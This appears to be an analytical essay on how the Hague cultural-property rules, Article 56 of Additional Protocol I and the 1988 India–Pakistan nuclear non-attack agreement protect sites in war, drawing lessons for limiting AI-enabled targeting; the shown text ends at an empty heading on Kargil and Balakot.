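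The submarine rule was weak in how it defined the target. In 1939 Britain could turn a protected freighter into something closer to a naval auxiliary by adding a gun and a radio procedure. The incendiary rule's weakness is its definition of the weapon, which lets a state keep a burning munition such as white phosphorus outside the rule by designing it mainly for smoke. A ban on using AI to track missile submarines would have the same weakness if it covered only software designed mainly for that purpose, because a navy could build a general system for finding ships and submarines and use it for the forbidden search.

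## Protected cultural sites under the 1954 Hague Convention

The 1954 Hague *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* protects a class of places from attack by any means, so it avoids disputes over the definition of a weapon, like the one about white phosphorus. Governments wrote it after the bombing, shelling and looting of the Second World War had ruined much of Europe's heritage. It covers monuments, archaeological sites, works of art and books "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", along with the museums, libraries and shelters that hold them.

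The 1954 Hague Convention prohibits attackers from directing hostilities against cultural property and defenders from using the property or its immediate surroundings for anything likely to expose it to damage. A government may not, for example, put artillery in its own cathedral square.

A state may waive both duties where "military necessity imperatively requires" it, but the convention does not define that phrase or say which officer may decide. The United States and Britain insisted on this clause in 1954 but did not join until 2009 and 2017. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in January 1999, with the papers printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Hague Convention and the Hague Protocol* (1999). When the United States joined, it recorded its understanding that the rules apply only to conventional weapons, so in the American view the convention does not limit targeting with nuclear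 weapons.

The convention's emblem is a blue and white shield. Marking ordinary cultural property with a single shield is optional. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* later created a separate sign for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.

### Special protection and its nearly empty register

The convention also offers a stronger status, special protection, to a limited number of historic centres, major monuments and refuges for movable treasures. These sites are listed in an international register and must carry three shields in wartime. To qualify, a site must have no military use and must stand at an "adequate distance" from any large industrial centre or important military objective, such as an airfield, a port or a main railway line. The convention does not specify the distance. A historic centre counts as in military use even if troops or supplies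 only pass through it.

Most famous monuments fail this test because they stand in cities that grew up around ports, stations and main roads. A monument can still qualify if its government promises not to use the nearby objective in wartime and plans in advance how to divert traffic. Few governments want to promise to close a main railway station during a war. Vatican City qualified with the help of Italy's promise not to use the Via Aurelia, the road beside it, for military purposes.

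Other parties can also object to an entry. Cambodia applied to register Angkor in 1972 but failed after objections from several states that did not recognise its government. For decades the register held only Vatican City and a few refuges in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, until Mexico added a group of archaeological sites in 2015. Most of the places admitted under the distance rule were unlikely to be attacked anyway.

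### What the 1999 protocol changed

Under the Second Protocol of 1999, reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024), a site can receive enhanced protection if it is heritage of the greatest importance for humanity, if national law gives it the highest level of protection, and if the party controlling it declares that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. This declaration replaced the distance requirement. A committee of states decides which sites to list, and in wartime it can list a site provisionally within weeks by a four-fifths vote.

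The protocol also narrowed the waiver for all cultural property. The table compares the rules for attacking a site.

| Level of protection | When an army may attack | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, 1954 | Military necessity imperatively requires it | Not stated |
| Special, 1954 | The enemy is misusing the site, or in exceptional cases of unavoidable necessity | For necessity, the commander of a division or larger force |
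| General, 1999 | The site's function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | The commander of a battalion or larger force, or of a smaller one if circumstances allow nothing else |
| Enhanced, 1999 | The site's use has made it a military objective, and attack is the only feasible way to end that use | The highest operational level of command, except in immediate self-defence |

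Under general law, an army may sometimes attack a bridge because of its location, before any enemy vehicle has reached it. The enhanced rule requires "use", so if the bridge has enhanced protection, the army must wait until the enemy is using it. It must then warn the enemy and allow a reasonable time to stop, unless immediate self-defence makes that impossible.

World Heritage status is separate from protection under the Hague Convention. The World Heritage Convention has no rules for commanders comparable to those in the table, but it does forbid its members to take deliberate measures that might damage a site in another member's territory. The Antiquities Coalition (2019), an American heritage group, therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that World Heritage status provides no additional legal protection.

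### From treaty to target database: Libya in 2011

A pilot or targeting officer does not look up treaty articles before a strike. Armed forces instead keep no-strike lists, which are registers of places they must not attack, with coordinates, and planners check proposed targets against them. NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya is the best-known case of experts supplying such a list for cultural sites. According to the ICRC's *Archaeological Site of Leptis Magna, Libya*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, it came together in four steps:

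1. Defence intelligence officials gathered a first set of sites through personal contacts, including civilian experts.
2. The US Committee of the Blue Shield, a heritage organisation named after the emblem, compiled a detailed list with Libyan historians and archaeologists.
3. Targeting staff loaded that list into their database, combined it with cultural sites already there and put them all on the official no-strike list.
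4. A few days after the campaign began, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, sent NATO a supplementary list.

Libyan government forces had put a radar station on a hilltop beside Ras al-Marqab, a small Roman fort near the ancient city of Leptis Magna, and placed five anti-aircraft guns next to the fort's walls. NATO aircraft destroyed the radar station and the guns. A team of heritage specialists visited on 29 September 2011 and found heaps of scrap metal, but only shallow shrapnel scratches on the walls. Libyan forces also allegedly hid troops and missiles in Leptis Magna itself, and NATO reports that the city was undamaged.

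Joris Kila, a Dutch specialist who inspected sites after the campaign, found no serious damage from NATO bombing, but he had helped to set up the list and so had a stake in the finding. The physical evidence at Ras al-Marqab is more persuasive, since the guns were destroyed and the walls beside them survived. Still, NATO controlled the air, had precision weapons and wanted to avoid bad publicity. The list helped a careful attacker identify where to take extra care, but the Libyan campaign is not evidence of how a list would affect an attacker who does not want to take care.

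American military officers at an archaeology conference wanted heritage experts to set priorities, because too many listed coordinates would overwhelm commanders. Software, including AI that proposes targets, can check thousands of entries, but a longer list still rules out more strikes, so commanders will push harder for exceptions.

### The Al Mahdi conviction

In 2012 the Islamist group Ansar Dine controlled Timbuktu in Mali and began destroying the tombs of Muslim saints, which it considered idolatrous. Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who ran its morality police, supervised the destruction of nine mausoleums and the door of a mosque. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced him to nine years in prison after he pleaded guilty. It was the court's first case solely about attacks on cultural property. Judges later cut the sentence by two years and set his liability for reparations at €2.7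 million.

The court convicted al-Mahdi without relying on the Hague Convention or the Second Protocol, because its own statute makes it a war crime to attack historic monuments and religious buildings that are not military objectives. The evidence was unusually good because cameras had filmed the destruction, al-Mahdi had explained it to journalists, and nobody could claim that the tombs had a military use. If a missile hit a cathedral, a prosecutor would have to prove what its crew had aimed at.

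The Second Protocol makes it a crime to attack a site with enhanced protection or to use one to support military action. But it exempts soldiers of states that have not joined, unless those states accept and apply the protocol. Russia, Israel and the United States have not joined.

### Damage from 2022 to 2026

UNESCO had verified damage to 560 cultural sites in Ukraine by 23 September 2026, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported in *UNESCO* (2026). They include 283 buildings of historical or artistic interest, 164 religious buildings and 43 museums. The figure was 526 in April. Ukraine's culture ministry counted 1,990 heritage sites damaged or destroyed by the end of July, according to Euromaidan Press' *47 sites destroyed, 1,943 damaged* (2026). UNESCO includes only cases it can confirm from several sources, and says its figure is not a total. Neither count separates deliberate attacks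 from near misses.

The most prominent case is the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery founded in the 11th century, with enhanced protection. A direct hit during a Russian air attack on 15 June 2026 set fire to its Dormition Cathedral, according to the *Statement of the Ukrainian National Committee* (2026) by ICOMOS Ukraine, the national branch of an association of heritage professionals. A survey in July found damage to more than 80 per cent of the cathedral's roof. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reported that UNESCO condemned the strike.

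Lebanon has made the heaviest use of emergency listing. The committee gave 34 Lebanese sites provisional enhanced protection in 2024. It added 39 at an extraordinary session in spring 2026, after war had resumed (Mullally, 2026, *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 cultural sites in Lebanon*). *UNESCO and Lebanon Condemn Israeli Attacks on Heritage Sites* (Fan, 2026) reports that three of the 73 sites were soon harmed. A shrine and minaret at the Chama' Citadel were destroyed on 13 April, Israeli forces bombarded archaeological areas in Tyre, and on 31 May they seized Beaufort Castle, a 12th-century Crusader fortress.

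In *UNESCO grants ‘enhanced protection’ to cultural heritage sites in the Middle East*, Sarkis (2026) reported that by April 2026 UNESCO had confirmed damage to four sites in Iran, including Tehran's Golestan Palace. It had received more than 20 damage reports from across the region. UNESCO checks these reports by visiting the sites or by comparing satellite images from before and after an attack. Satellite images clearly show damage such as a missing roof, but they are poor at revealing structural damage such as a cracked foundation.

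### Does marking a site help an enemy?

A common objection to emblems and lists is that they show an enemy what to destroy. Some heritage workers in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s reported that gunners aimed at the blue shield. The most uncomfortable example is Timbuktu, which UNESCO's World Heritage Committee put on its list of endangered sites on 28 June 2012. Ansar Dine began breaking up the city's mausoleums two days later.

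The timing suggests that the listing provoked Ansar Dine, or at least gave it an audience. But everyone in Timbuktu already knew where the tombs were, and the group had religious reasons to destroy them anyway. The coordinates of any famous monument are easy to find, so marking it gives an enemy almost no new information. Marking does help a crew trying to avoid the building, and it makes ignorance a poor defence in court. Protective emblems were visible in the Old Town of Dubrovnik when Yugoslav forces shelled it in 1991, and judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later cited them as evidence that the attackers knew what they were hitting.

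Lebanon's government evidently thought marking was worth the risk. It applied for international help with marking in March 2026, during the war, according to Libnanews' *Unesco* (2026).

The objection is much stronger for places whose safety depends on secrecy. A warehouse where a museum has hidden its paintings may be safer without the shield emblem on its roof. The same distinction applies to nuclear installations. Publishing a list of power reactors or missile silos would reveal little, but publishing the hiding places of mobile launchers would give an attacker the information it most needs.

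### Military assets beside protected sites

The 1999 protocol replaces the 1954 distance rule with a requirement that states avoid placing military objectives near cultural property "to the maximum extent feasible". This allows many more sites to qualify, but their protection depends on the party that controls the territory keeping its commitments.

The government that asked for protection of Beaufort Castle may not have controlled it. *Outrage as Unesco set to declare IDF-occupied Beaufort Castle ‘endangered’* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, built an extensive tunnel network under the castle. It also reports complaints that UNESCO had kept silent about Hezbollah's presence for years. On the night of 30 July 2026, about a week after the castle joined the World Heritage List, Israel detonated about 700 tonnes of explosives nearby. Its leaders said the army had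 destroyed "terror tunnels in the Beaufort area", as quoted in Naharnet's *Israel carries out huge detonations near Beaufort castle* (2026). Lebanon's culture ministry said the blasts took place opposite the fortress and warned about vibrations.

ICOMOS Lebanon (2026) argues that Israel reportedly had smaller, more precise methods and had used them at the same site on 13 July. If so, the 700-tonne blast is hard to reconcile with the duty to take all feasible precautions, even if the tunnels were a lawful target. But Geranpayeh (2026) noted in *Unesco urged to investigate after Israeli forces trigger explosions* that outsiders could not inspect the castle while Israel occupied the area. The extent of the damage and the exact position of the tunnels therefore remained unknown.

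Drafters of a rule for nuclear installations would face the same choice. Requiring a safe distance from conventional forces would exclude Russia's bomber bases and many command posts from protection. Without such a requirement, a state could shelter ordinary aircraft beside protected ones.

### Who may declare a waiver

Both treaties reserve the waiver decision for senior officers to guard against abuse. A junior officer under fire has more reason than a distant general to call an attack necessary, but the general may take too long to reach. This is probably why the 1999 protocol gives the decision to battalion commanders for ordinary sites.

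Requiring a senior officer to approve an attack does not correct bad intelligence. In February 1944 Allied bombers destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, after the decision went up to General Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies there. The Allies believed that German troops were using the abbey. The Germans had positions close by but none inside, and after the bombing they moved into the ruins, which gave them excellent cover. A rule that required evidence of military use might have done more good than one that required approval from a more senior officer. Under the 1999 protocol the attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, but nobody outside the attacker's chain of command reviews the decision before the attack.

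The warning requirement would have a much greater effect on mobile missiles than on castles. A warning gives enemy soldiers time to leave a castle, which may save the building, but it would also give a mobile launcher time to drive away. A waiver copied from the enhanced rule would therefore come close to banning attacks on launchers. However, the rule requires no warning in cases of immediate self-defence, and a state that feared an imminent nuclear launch would claim that exception.

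## Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations under the Geneva Conventions

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I can forbid attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations even when they are military objectives, because the water or radioactive material they hold could kill civilians far from the target. When British bombers breached the Möhne dam in Germany in 1943, the flood killed at least 1,300 people, many of them foreign forced labourers. Article 56 is stricter than the 1999 Hague rules, which sometimes allow an army to attack a castle once the enemy has turned it into a military position.

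### What Article 56 forbids

Article 56 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* bans attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if an attack "may cause the release of dangerous forces and consequent severe losses" among civilians. The article omits the usual weighing of civilian harm against military gain, so if severe losses are a real possibility, the attack is unlawful whatever it would achieve.

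In *Dangerous forces*, ICRC legal advisers Zeith and Giorgou stress the word "may" in Article 56 of Additional Protocol I. They read it to mean that an attacker must hold fire unless it can rule out a release of dangerous forces that causes severe civilian losses. The article doesn't define how many deaths count as severe, but they include people who would die years later from radiation-induced illness or from contaminated food and water. They would also have the attacker consider the plant's condition, such as whether it has outside power and enough staff. A strike that a well-supplied power station could withstand might therefore be illegal against one already running on emergency generators.

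The ban also covers other military objectives at these installations or "in the vicinity", if attacking them could cause the same kind of release. The article sets no distance, so whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the weapon. Firing unguided rockets at a gun position 300 metres from a reactor might be unlawful even if firing one small guided missile at it would not be.

### When the protection ends

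An installation can lose this special protection if it gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to stop that support. The kind of support that counts depends on the type of installation.

| Target | Support that can end its special protection |
| --- | --- |
| Dam or dyke | Military use outside its normal function, such as forming part of a fortified line |
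| Nuclear power station | Supplying electricity to military operations |
| Other military objective at or near one of these | Any use that supports military operations |

A nuclear station can therefore lose its protection only because of the electricity it supplies. Stationing soldiers in the turbine hall does not make the reactor a lawful target, although attacking the soldiers themselves may sometimes be lawful.

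Lawyers disagree about when a nuclear plant's electricity supply counts as regular, significant and direct support for military operations. In Völkerrechtsblog's *How Are Nuclear Power Plants Protected by Law During War?* (2022), Anne Dienelt of the University of Hamburg assumed that Ukraine's nuclear plants were supplying both civilians and the armed forces. She counted this as regular and direct support, but doubted that it was significant. Zeith and Giorgou do not count supplying arms factories or a national grid as direct support, even if the army relies on that grid. Their reading seems better, because nearly every nuclear station feeds a grid that some army uses, so on Dienelt's reading most stations would already meet two of the three conditions.

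Even a station that supplied a military base directly would keep its protection if the attacker could cut the line to the base instead.

In *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, John Carlson, a fellow at a disarmament centre in Vienna, finds the exception confusing because it seems to allow an attack that causes severe civilian losses, yet the same article keeps civilians under all the protection of general law. The two clauses are consistent if the exception lifts only the absolute ban and restores the ordinary test, which weighs civilian harm against military gain. Zeith and Giorgou read it this way and find it difficult to imagine an attack that spread radiation unpredictably passing that test. Protocol II, which applies to civil wars, has the same ban with no exception.

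### Defensive weapons, reprisals and the orange circles

Governments must "endeavour" to keep military objectives away from these installations, which is weaker than a duty to keep them away. They may place weapons there solely for defence, if the weapons can only repel an attack, and the enemy may not target those defences. Zeith and Giorgou would allow anti-aircraft guns, guards with light weapons, and return fire against artillery shelling the plant.

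Aircraft are harder to deal with, because an air-defence crew may not know whether one is attacking the plant or flying past it to another target. If the crew fires at every aircraft, it is providing general air defence from beside a reactor and may draw fire onto the plant.

Article 56 also prohibits reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts in retaliation for an enemy's violations. Dienelt notes that Ukraine therefore could not lawfully answer an attack on one of its nuclear plants by attacking one in Russia.

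The special sign for these installations is three bright orange circles in a row. Displaying it is optional, and an unmarked station has the same protection. Zeith and Giorgou recommend that governments also send the enemy a list of these installations and their locations, for example through the ICRC.

### What the article leaves out

Carlson recounts that the drafters originally meant nuclear power stations as an example of a wider group, but states could not agree to extend the rule to other nuclear facilities. The final text leaves out:

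- research reactors;
- enrichment plants and fuel factories;
- reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel;
- separate stores for spent fuel and high-level waste.

The omitted facilities are not equally dangerous. Janakan Muthukumar of Carleton University points out in *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that a densely packed pool of hot spent fuel can be extremely dangerous if it loses its water. Damage to many research reactors, or to spent fuel in dry casks, would be more likely to contaminate only the surrounding area. A rule based on the amount and type of radioactive material would match the danger better, but commanders would find it harder to apply than a list of building types, and the enemy may not publish what a building contains.

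The ban does not cover a nuclear power station if destroying it could not release much radioactive material. Unfinished reactors, like those Iraq bombed at Bushehr in Iran in the 1980s, contain little or none, so only the general laws of war protect them.

### Who has to obey it

Protocol I has 174 parties by Carlson's count. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, so they have only a general duty not to defeat its purpose. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that the United States did not support Article 56 and did not regard it as customary law. American forces would therefore weigh harm against gain for a nuclear station that had become a military objective, as they would for any other military objective.

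Britain and France joined with reservations to Article 56, refusing to promise absolute protection to installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort and promising precautions instead. Britain added that it would attack such an installation directly only with approval from a high level of command. Contributing to a war effort is a much looser test than the article's test of regular, significant and direct support, and a station that powers arms factories could easily meet it. Russia and Ukraine made no reservation to the article.

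Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, fills part of the gap. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, conclude from state practice that armed forces must take "particular care" when attacking dams, dykes, nuclear power stations or targets near them. The rule gives civilians some protection in wars that involve the United States or Israel. But it permits attacks on an installation that has become a military objective, and it covers only the same three types of installation, so an enrichment plant gets no more protection from it than any other factory.

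### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian troops attacked and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. The plant has six reactors, more than any other in Europe, and had supplied a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. The fighting set fire to an administrative building but did not damage the reactors. Article 56 does not prohibit an army from capturing a power station, but it restricts firing at the station or its guards. An assault with heavy weapons on a plant with working reactors is hard to reconcile with that restriction.

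Russia then moved military equipment onto the site. The protocol also covers a state's attacks on its own territory under enemy control, so Ukraine and Russia have the same duties towards the plant. The reactors shut down in 2022 and supply no electricity, so the exception for military power supply cannot apply to the station itself. Ukraine could at most claim a right to attack particular Russian weapons there, if all the conditions were met.

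A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling because its fuel continues to give off heat. Its cooling pumps then depend on outside electricity or, as a last resort, diesel generators. Carlson considers a loss of cooling the most likely kind of accident. He wrote this in September 2022, after shelling had damaged the plant's external power supply and spent fuel storage area.

Article 56 deals poorly with this danger. A power line beside the plant may come under the rule on nearby targets, but a substation 100 km away probably does not. Dienelt suggested power lines and transformers as lawful, less harmful targets for an attacker who wants to stop a plant from supplying electricity. That makes sense if the only concern is the power leaving the plant, but the same lines supply the plant when its reactors stop. Targeting software that checked proposed strikes only against a list of reactor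 sites would treat a substation the plant depends on as an ordinary part of the grid.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to cover what the treaty leaves out. In March 2022 its director general, Rafael Grossi, set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety in war, which include secure outside power and staff who can work without undue pressure. In June 2023 Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, listed five principles for Zaporizhzhia that he had presented to the UN Security Council a week earlier:

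1. Nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it.
2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons, or as a base for troops who could attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power at risk.
4. All systems essential to its safe operation should have protection from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should undermine these principles.

Russia's UN ambassador replied that the proposals matched measures Russia had already been taking, but he did not explicitly commit to them, according to RFE/RL. Ukraine's ambassador wanted them to also require Russia to withdraw from the plant. IAEA experts live at the site and report violations publicly, so these principles are much better monitored than the rules on submarine warfare, incendiary weapons or cultural property. The agency can confirm damage, but it often does not name the attacker.

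A drone punched a hole in the wall of a turbine hall at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 30 May 2026. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi called it the first direct impact on the site since April 2024, Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* reported, but the agency did not say who was responsible. A month later, drones badly damaged a fire station that backs up the plant's own fire brigade, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026). The Straits Times' *Russia says Ukraine hit two facilities at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reported that the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, accused Ukraine of attacking a laboratory and a waste-processing plant in October. Rosatom also blamed Ukraine when a drone killed a plant electrician on 9 November. Katola's *Drone kills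 Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (2026) reported that the IAEA again did not say who was responsible.

### The plant's condition in late 2026

By June 2023 the Zaporizhzhia plant had lost all outside power seven times. It did so for the 28th time on 25 November 2026, when fighting reportedly cut its last working line. The main 750-kilovolt line had been out of service since 24 March, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

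According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), four diesel generators started automatically at the plant, and operators later stopped two to save fuel. They also turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the spent fuel cooling pumps at two units running. The cooling water was still within normal limits but getting warmer, so they would have to restart the pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days. The plant then received another 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

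On 5 December Russia and Ukraine began a local ceasefire, the ninth the IAEA had arranged around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Crews reconnected the plant's power line at 5:46 that evening, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026). A similar truce had ended an 18-day outage in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The plant still depends on a single line.

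Hendrix (2026) argues in *The fraying norm keeping nuclear reactors off-limits* that the restraint around reactors is weakening. The repair truces are evidence against this, because two armies fighting over the plant have repeatedly stopped so that engineers could work on it, though they have not agreed to leave the power lines alone afterwards. The war has also caused no major release of radiation so far, but Article 56 may have little to do with that. The reactors have strong containment buildings, their fuel has been cooling for years, and fallout could harm either side.

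### Kakhovka and Chernobyl

The Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river collapsed on 6 June 2023 and flooded towns and villages on both banks. The Associated Press later found that hundreds of people had died in the town of Oleshky alone. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Engineers and explosives experts consulted by *The New York Times* thought an explosion inside the dam was the most likely cause, which points to Russia because it controlled the dam.

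If Russia blew up the dam, lawyers still have to decide whether that was an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Flooding ground in front of an enemy's advance probably qualifies, whoever holds the dam, though a defence lawyer might argue that Russia had demolished a structure under its own control. A clearer rule would prohibit anyone from deliberately releasing the water.

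The reservoir also supplied the cooling pond at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, about 120 km upstream. Staff there drilled wells to replace the water, but the wells provided enough only because the reactors had already shut down. The loss of one protected installation therefore endangered another that was too far away to normally count as being in its vicinity.

On 14 February 2025 a drone hit the steel arch over the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The IAEA's *Update 276* (2025) recorded a hole about six metres across and smouldering fires, but radiation levels were normal. In December 2025 the agency concluded that the arch could no longer confine radioactive material, though its main structure was sound.

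Article 56 may not cover the arch at Chernobyl. The plant has generated no electricity since 2000, so a court might not count it as a generating station. The article is even less likely to cover a separate spent fuel store in the area. World Nuclear News reported drones within 100 metres of that store in November 2026.

### The argument for anticipatory restraint

Muthukumar argues that armed forces should hold back well before an attack threatens a reactor directly, because the danger at a plant like Zaporizhzhia builds up through many smaller losses. He does not propose a new treaty. In his view the existing duty to take precautions, in Article 57, already requires more than armies usually assume. He wants states to put it into their targeting guidance in four ways:

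- They would presume that cooling systems, containment, emergency generators and outside power connections at the most dangerous sites are off limits.
- An attacker relying on the exception in Article 56 would need evidence about the particular plant. The presence of troops there would not be enough.
- Commanders would choose temporary or reversible measures where these could achieve the same military result with less danger.
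- Planners would write down, before the strike, how radiation might escape and what alternatives they had considered.

His main reason is that planners cannot reliably estimate in wartime how far radiation would spread or how long it would last, so they cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain in the usual way. He wants them to treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

One objection to interpreting Article 56 generously is that it would impose an obligation states rejected in the 1970s, when they refused to extend the article beyond power stations. But Muthukumar relies mainly on the duty of precaution, which applies to all targets and which the United States accepts in general terms. His proposal could therefore apply to countries that reject Article 56, if they agree with him about what precaution requires.

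Armies would probably object more to losing power lines as targets, because the substations that power a reactor's cooling systems may also supply railways and weapons factories. The list of protected substations might be fairly short, since an IAEA mission in early 2026 was assessing ten Ukrainian substations crucial to nuclear safety. But publishing it would show an enemy which substations to hit if it wanted to cause a nuclear emergency.

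The attacker would prepare the written assessment and keep it secret, which is also a problem with the Hague waiver. Muthukumar accepts that no new body would judge the assessment, but hopes that having to write it would discourage weak excuses. That might work in an air force whose lawyers already review its strikes, but it would do little about drones that neither side admits sending.

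## The India–Pakistan agreement not to attack nuclear installations

India has not signed Protocol I and Pakistan has not ratified it, so Article 56 binds neither of them. Since 1991, however, they have had their own ban, which is wider than Article 56 because it covers enrichment plants and research reactors as well as power stations, and stricter because it has no exception for military need.

### How two rivals came to sign it

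After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials feared that India would do the same to their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The agreement grew out of this fear. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes intelligence reports of a possible Indian strike, perhaps with help from Israel or from Soviet forces in Afghanistan. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to a strike by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai.

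Pakistan had recently bought American F-16 fighters, which made the threat believable. Akhtar and Neog, a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, add in *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) that India came to fear for its own nuclear sites. So both countries stood to gain from a deal. On 17 December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and their officials held three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty.

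India and Pakistan were already negotiating when, in the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise, Operation Brasstacks, which revived Pakistani fears of an attack. The crisis may have added some urgency to the talks. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988, during a summit between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. It entered into force on 27 January 1991.

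The history of the agreement points to a strategic motive. Pakistan wanted to protect a weapons programme it had not admitted to having, and India's foreign minister told parliament in 1985 that the aim was to reassure Pakistan. Akhtar and Neog describe the agreement's purpose as protecting civilians from radioactive fallout. That is one of its effects, but the preamble mentions peace and mutual trust, not civilians or radiation. The Reagan administration encouraged the talks in the hope that they would lead to limits on both nuclear programmes. No such limits followed, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

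### What the text bans

The agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has three short articles. The first bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly" any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation or facility in the other. The second requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and whenever anything changes. The third covers ratification.

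The first article also defines what the ban protects:

- power and research reactors;
- plants for making fuel, enriching uranium, separating isotopes and reprocessing used fuel;
- any other installation with nuclear fuel or nuclear material "in any form";
- places that store significant quantities of radioactive material.

This list fills most of the gaps in Article 56. The ban on encouraging an attack "indirectly" would also cover India helping Israel to bomb Kahuta, which Pakistan feared.

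The words "aimed at" limit the ban to deliberate attacks. In 2022 India launched a BrahMos cruise missile towards Pakistan by accident. If it had hit a reactor, India would not have broken the agreement. The ban also does not clearly protect the power lines that a reactor needs for cooling if an attacker hits them only to cut off electricity to an army base.

The agreement has no inspections, no penalties and no body to hear complaints. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contact about how the agreement was working, but India suspected that this would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave way. The agreement has no military necessity waiver, so neither government can justify an attack on a covered site under it by claiming to have had no alternative. Carlson notes that this ban, unlike Article 56, is unqualified.

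### Whether weapon sites count

The definition does not distinguish between civilian and military facilities. An enrichment plant has the same protection whether its uranium is for a power station or a bomb. A warhead store also seems to qualify, because a warhead contains nuclear material and the text covers such material in any form. Some people interpret "installation" as the military term and "facility" as the civilian one. Using both words would then have allowed two countries with undeclared weapons programmes to cover military sites without saying so. Others think the two words mean the same thing.

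An air base, missile unit or command post may be essential to a nuclear attack, but it falls outside the agreement's definition unless it holds nuclear material. The agreement therefore protects the places where a country makes or stores material for its weapons better than it protects the means of delivering them.

The ban also seems to protect unlisted sites. It applies to "any nuclear installation or facility" and does not mention the lists. Mehmood treats the status of unlisted sites as an open question, but on the plain wording, an attack on an undeclared enrichment plant would be a breach.

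### The yearly lists

Diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad hand over the lists at the same time. The first exchange took place on 1 January 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), and the 35th on 1 January 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The governments announce each exchange but do not publish the lists, and only those from 1999 have become public.

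The 1999 lists give coordinates only in degrees and minutes. A minute of latitude is a little under 2 km, so rounding to the nearest minute can move a site by about 1 km. Mehmood estimates that the listed point may be off by another 2 to 5 km. If so, the site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of up to 6 km, an area of up to about 113 square km. For some sensitive installations, the lists give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

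The lists give only approximate locations, which addresses critics' fear that they would help an enemy plan a surprise attack but also makes them less useful for preventing accidental strikes. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces enter the coordinates in their weapons and plans as places not to hit, but he offers no direct evidence. A planner would also need other intelligence to tell which building in the area was nuclear. Even so, exchanging approximate locations is a possible model for limiting AI-enabled targeting, since it identifies protected sites without fully revealing them.

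The first exchange of lists quickly led to a dispute. On 8 January 1992 a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed this, and neither has since publicly accused the other of leaving sites out. Akhtar and Neog point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete, because they are secret and nobody verifies them.

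Mehmood argues that leaving a site off the list would not be a violation, because each country may choose what to list. The agreement's text does not support him very well. It requires each country to give the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", and Pakistan's foreign ministry says this duty covers those within the agreement's definition. He may still be right about what happens in practice, since both countries have secrets to keep and neither gains much by complaining.

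Critics such as the analyst Toby Dalton consider the exchange of lists largely symbolic now that satellites can find most nuclear plants. But it shows that both governments still consider themselves bound by the agreement. In April 2025 India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had survived earlier crises between the two countries, but it still exchanged nuclear lists with Pakistan the following January.

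### From Kargil to Balakot

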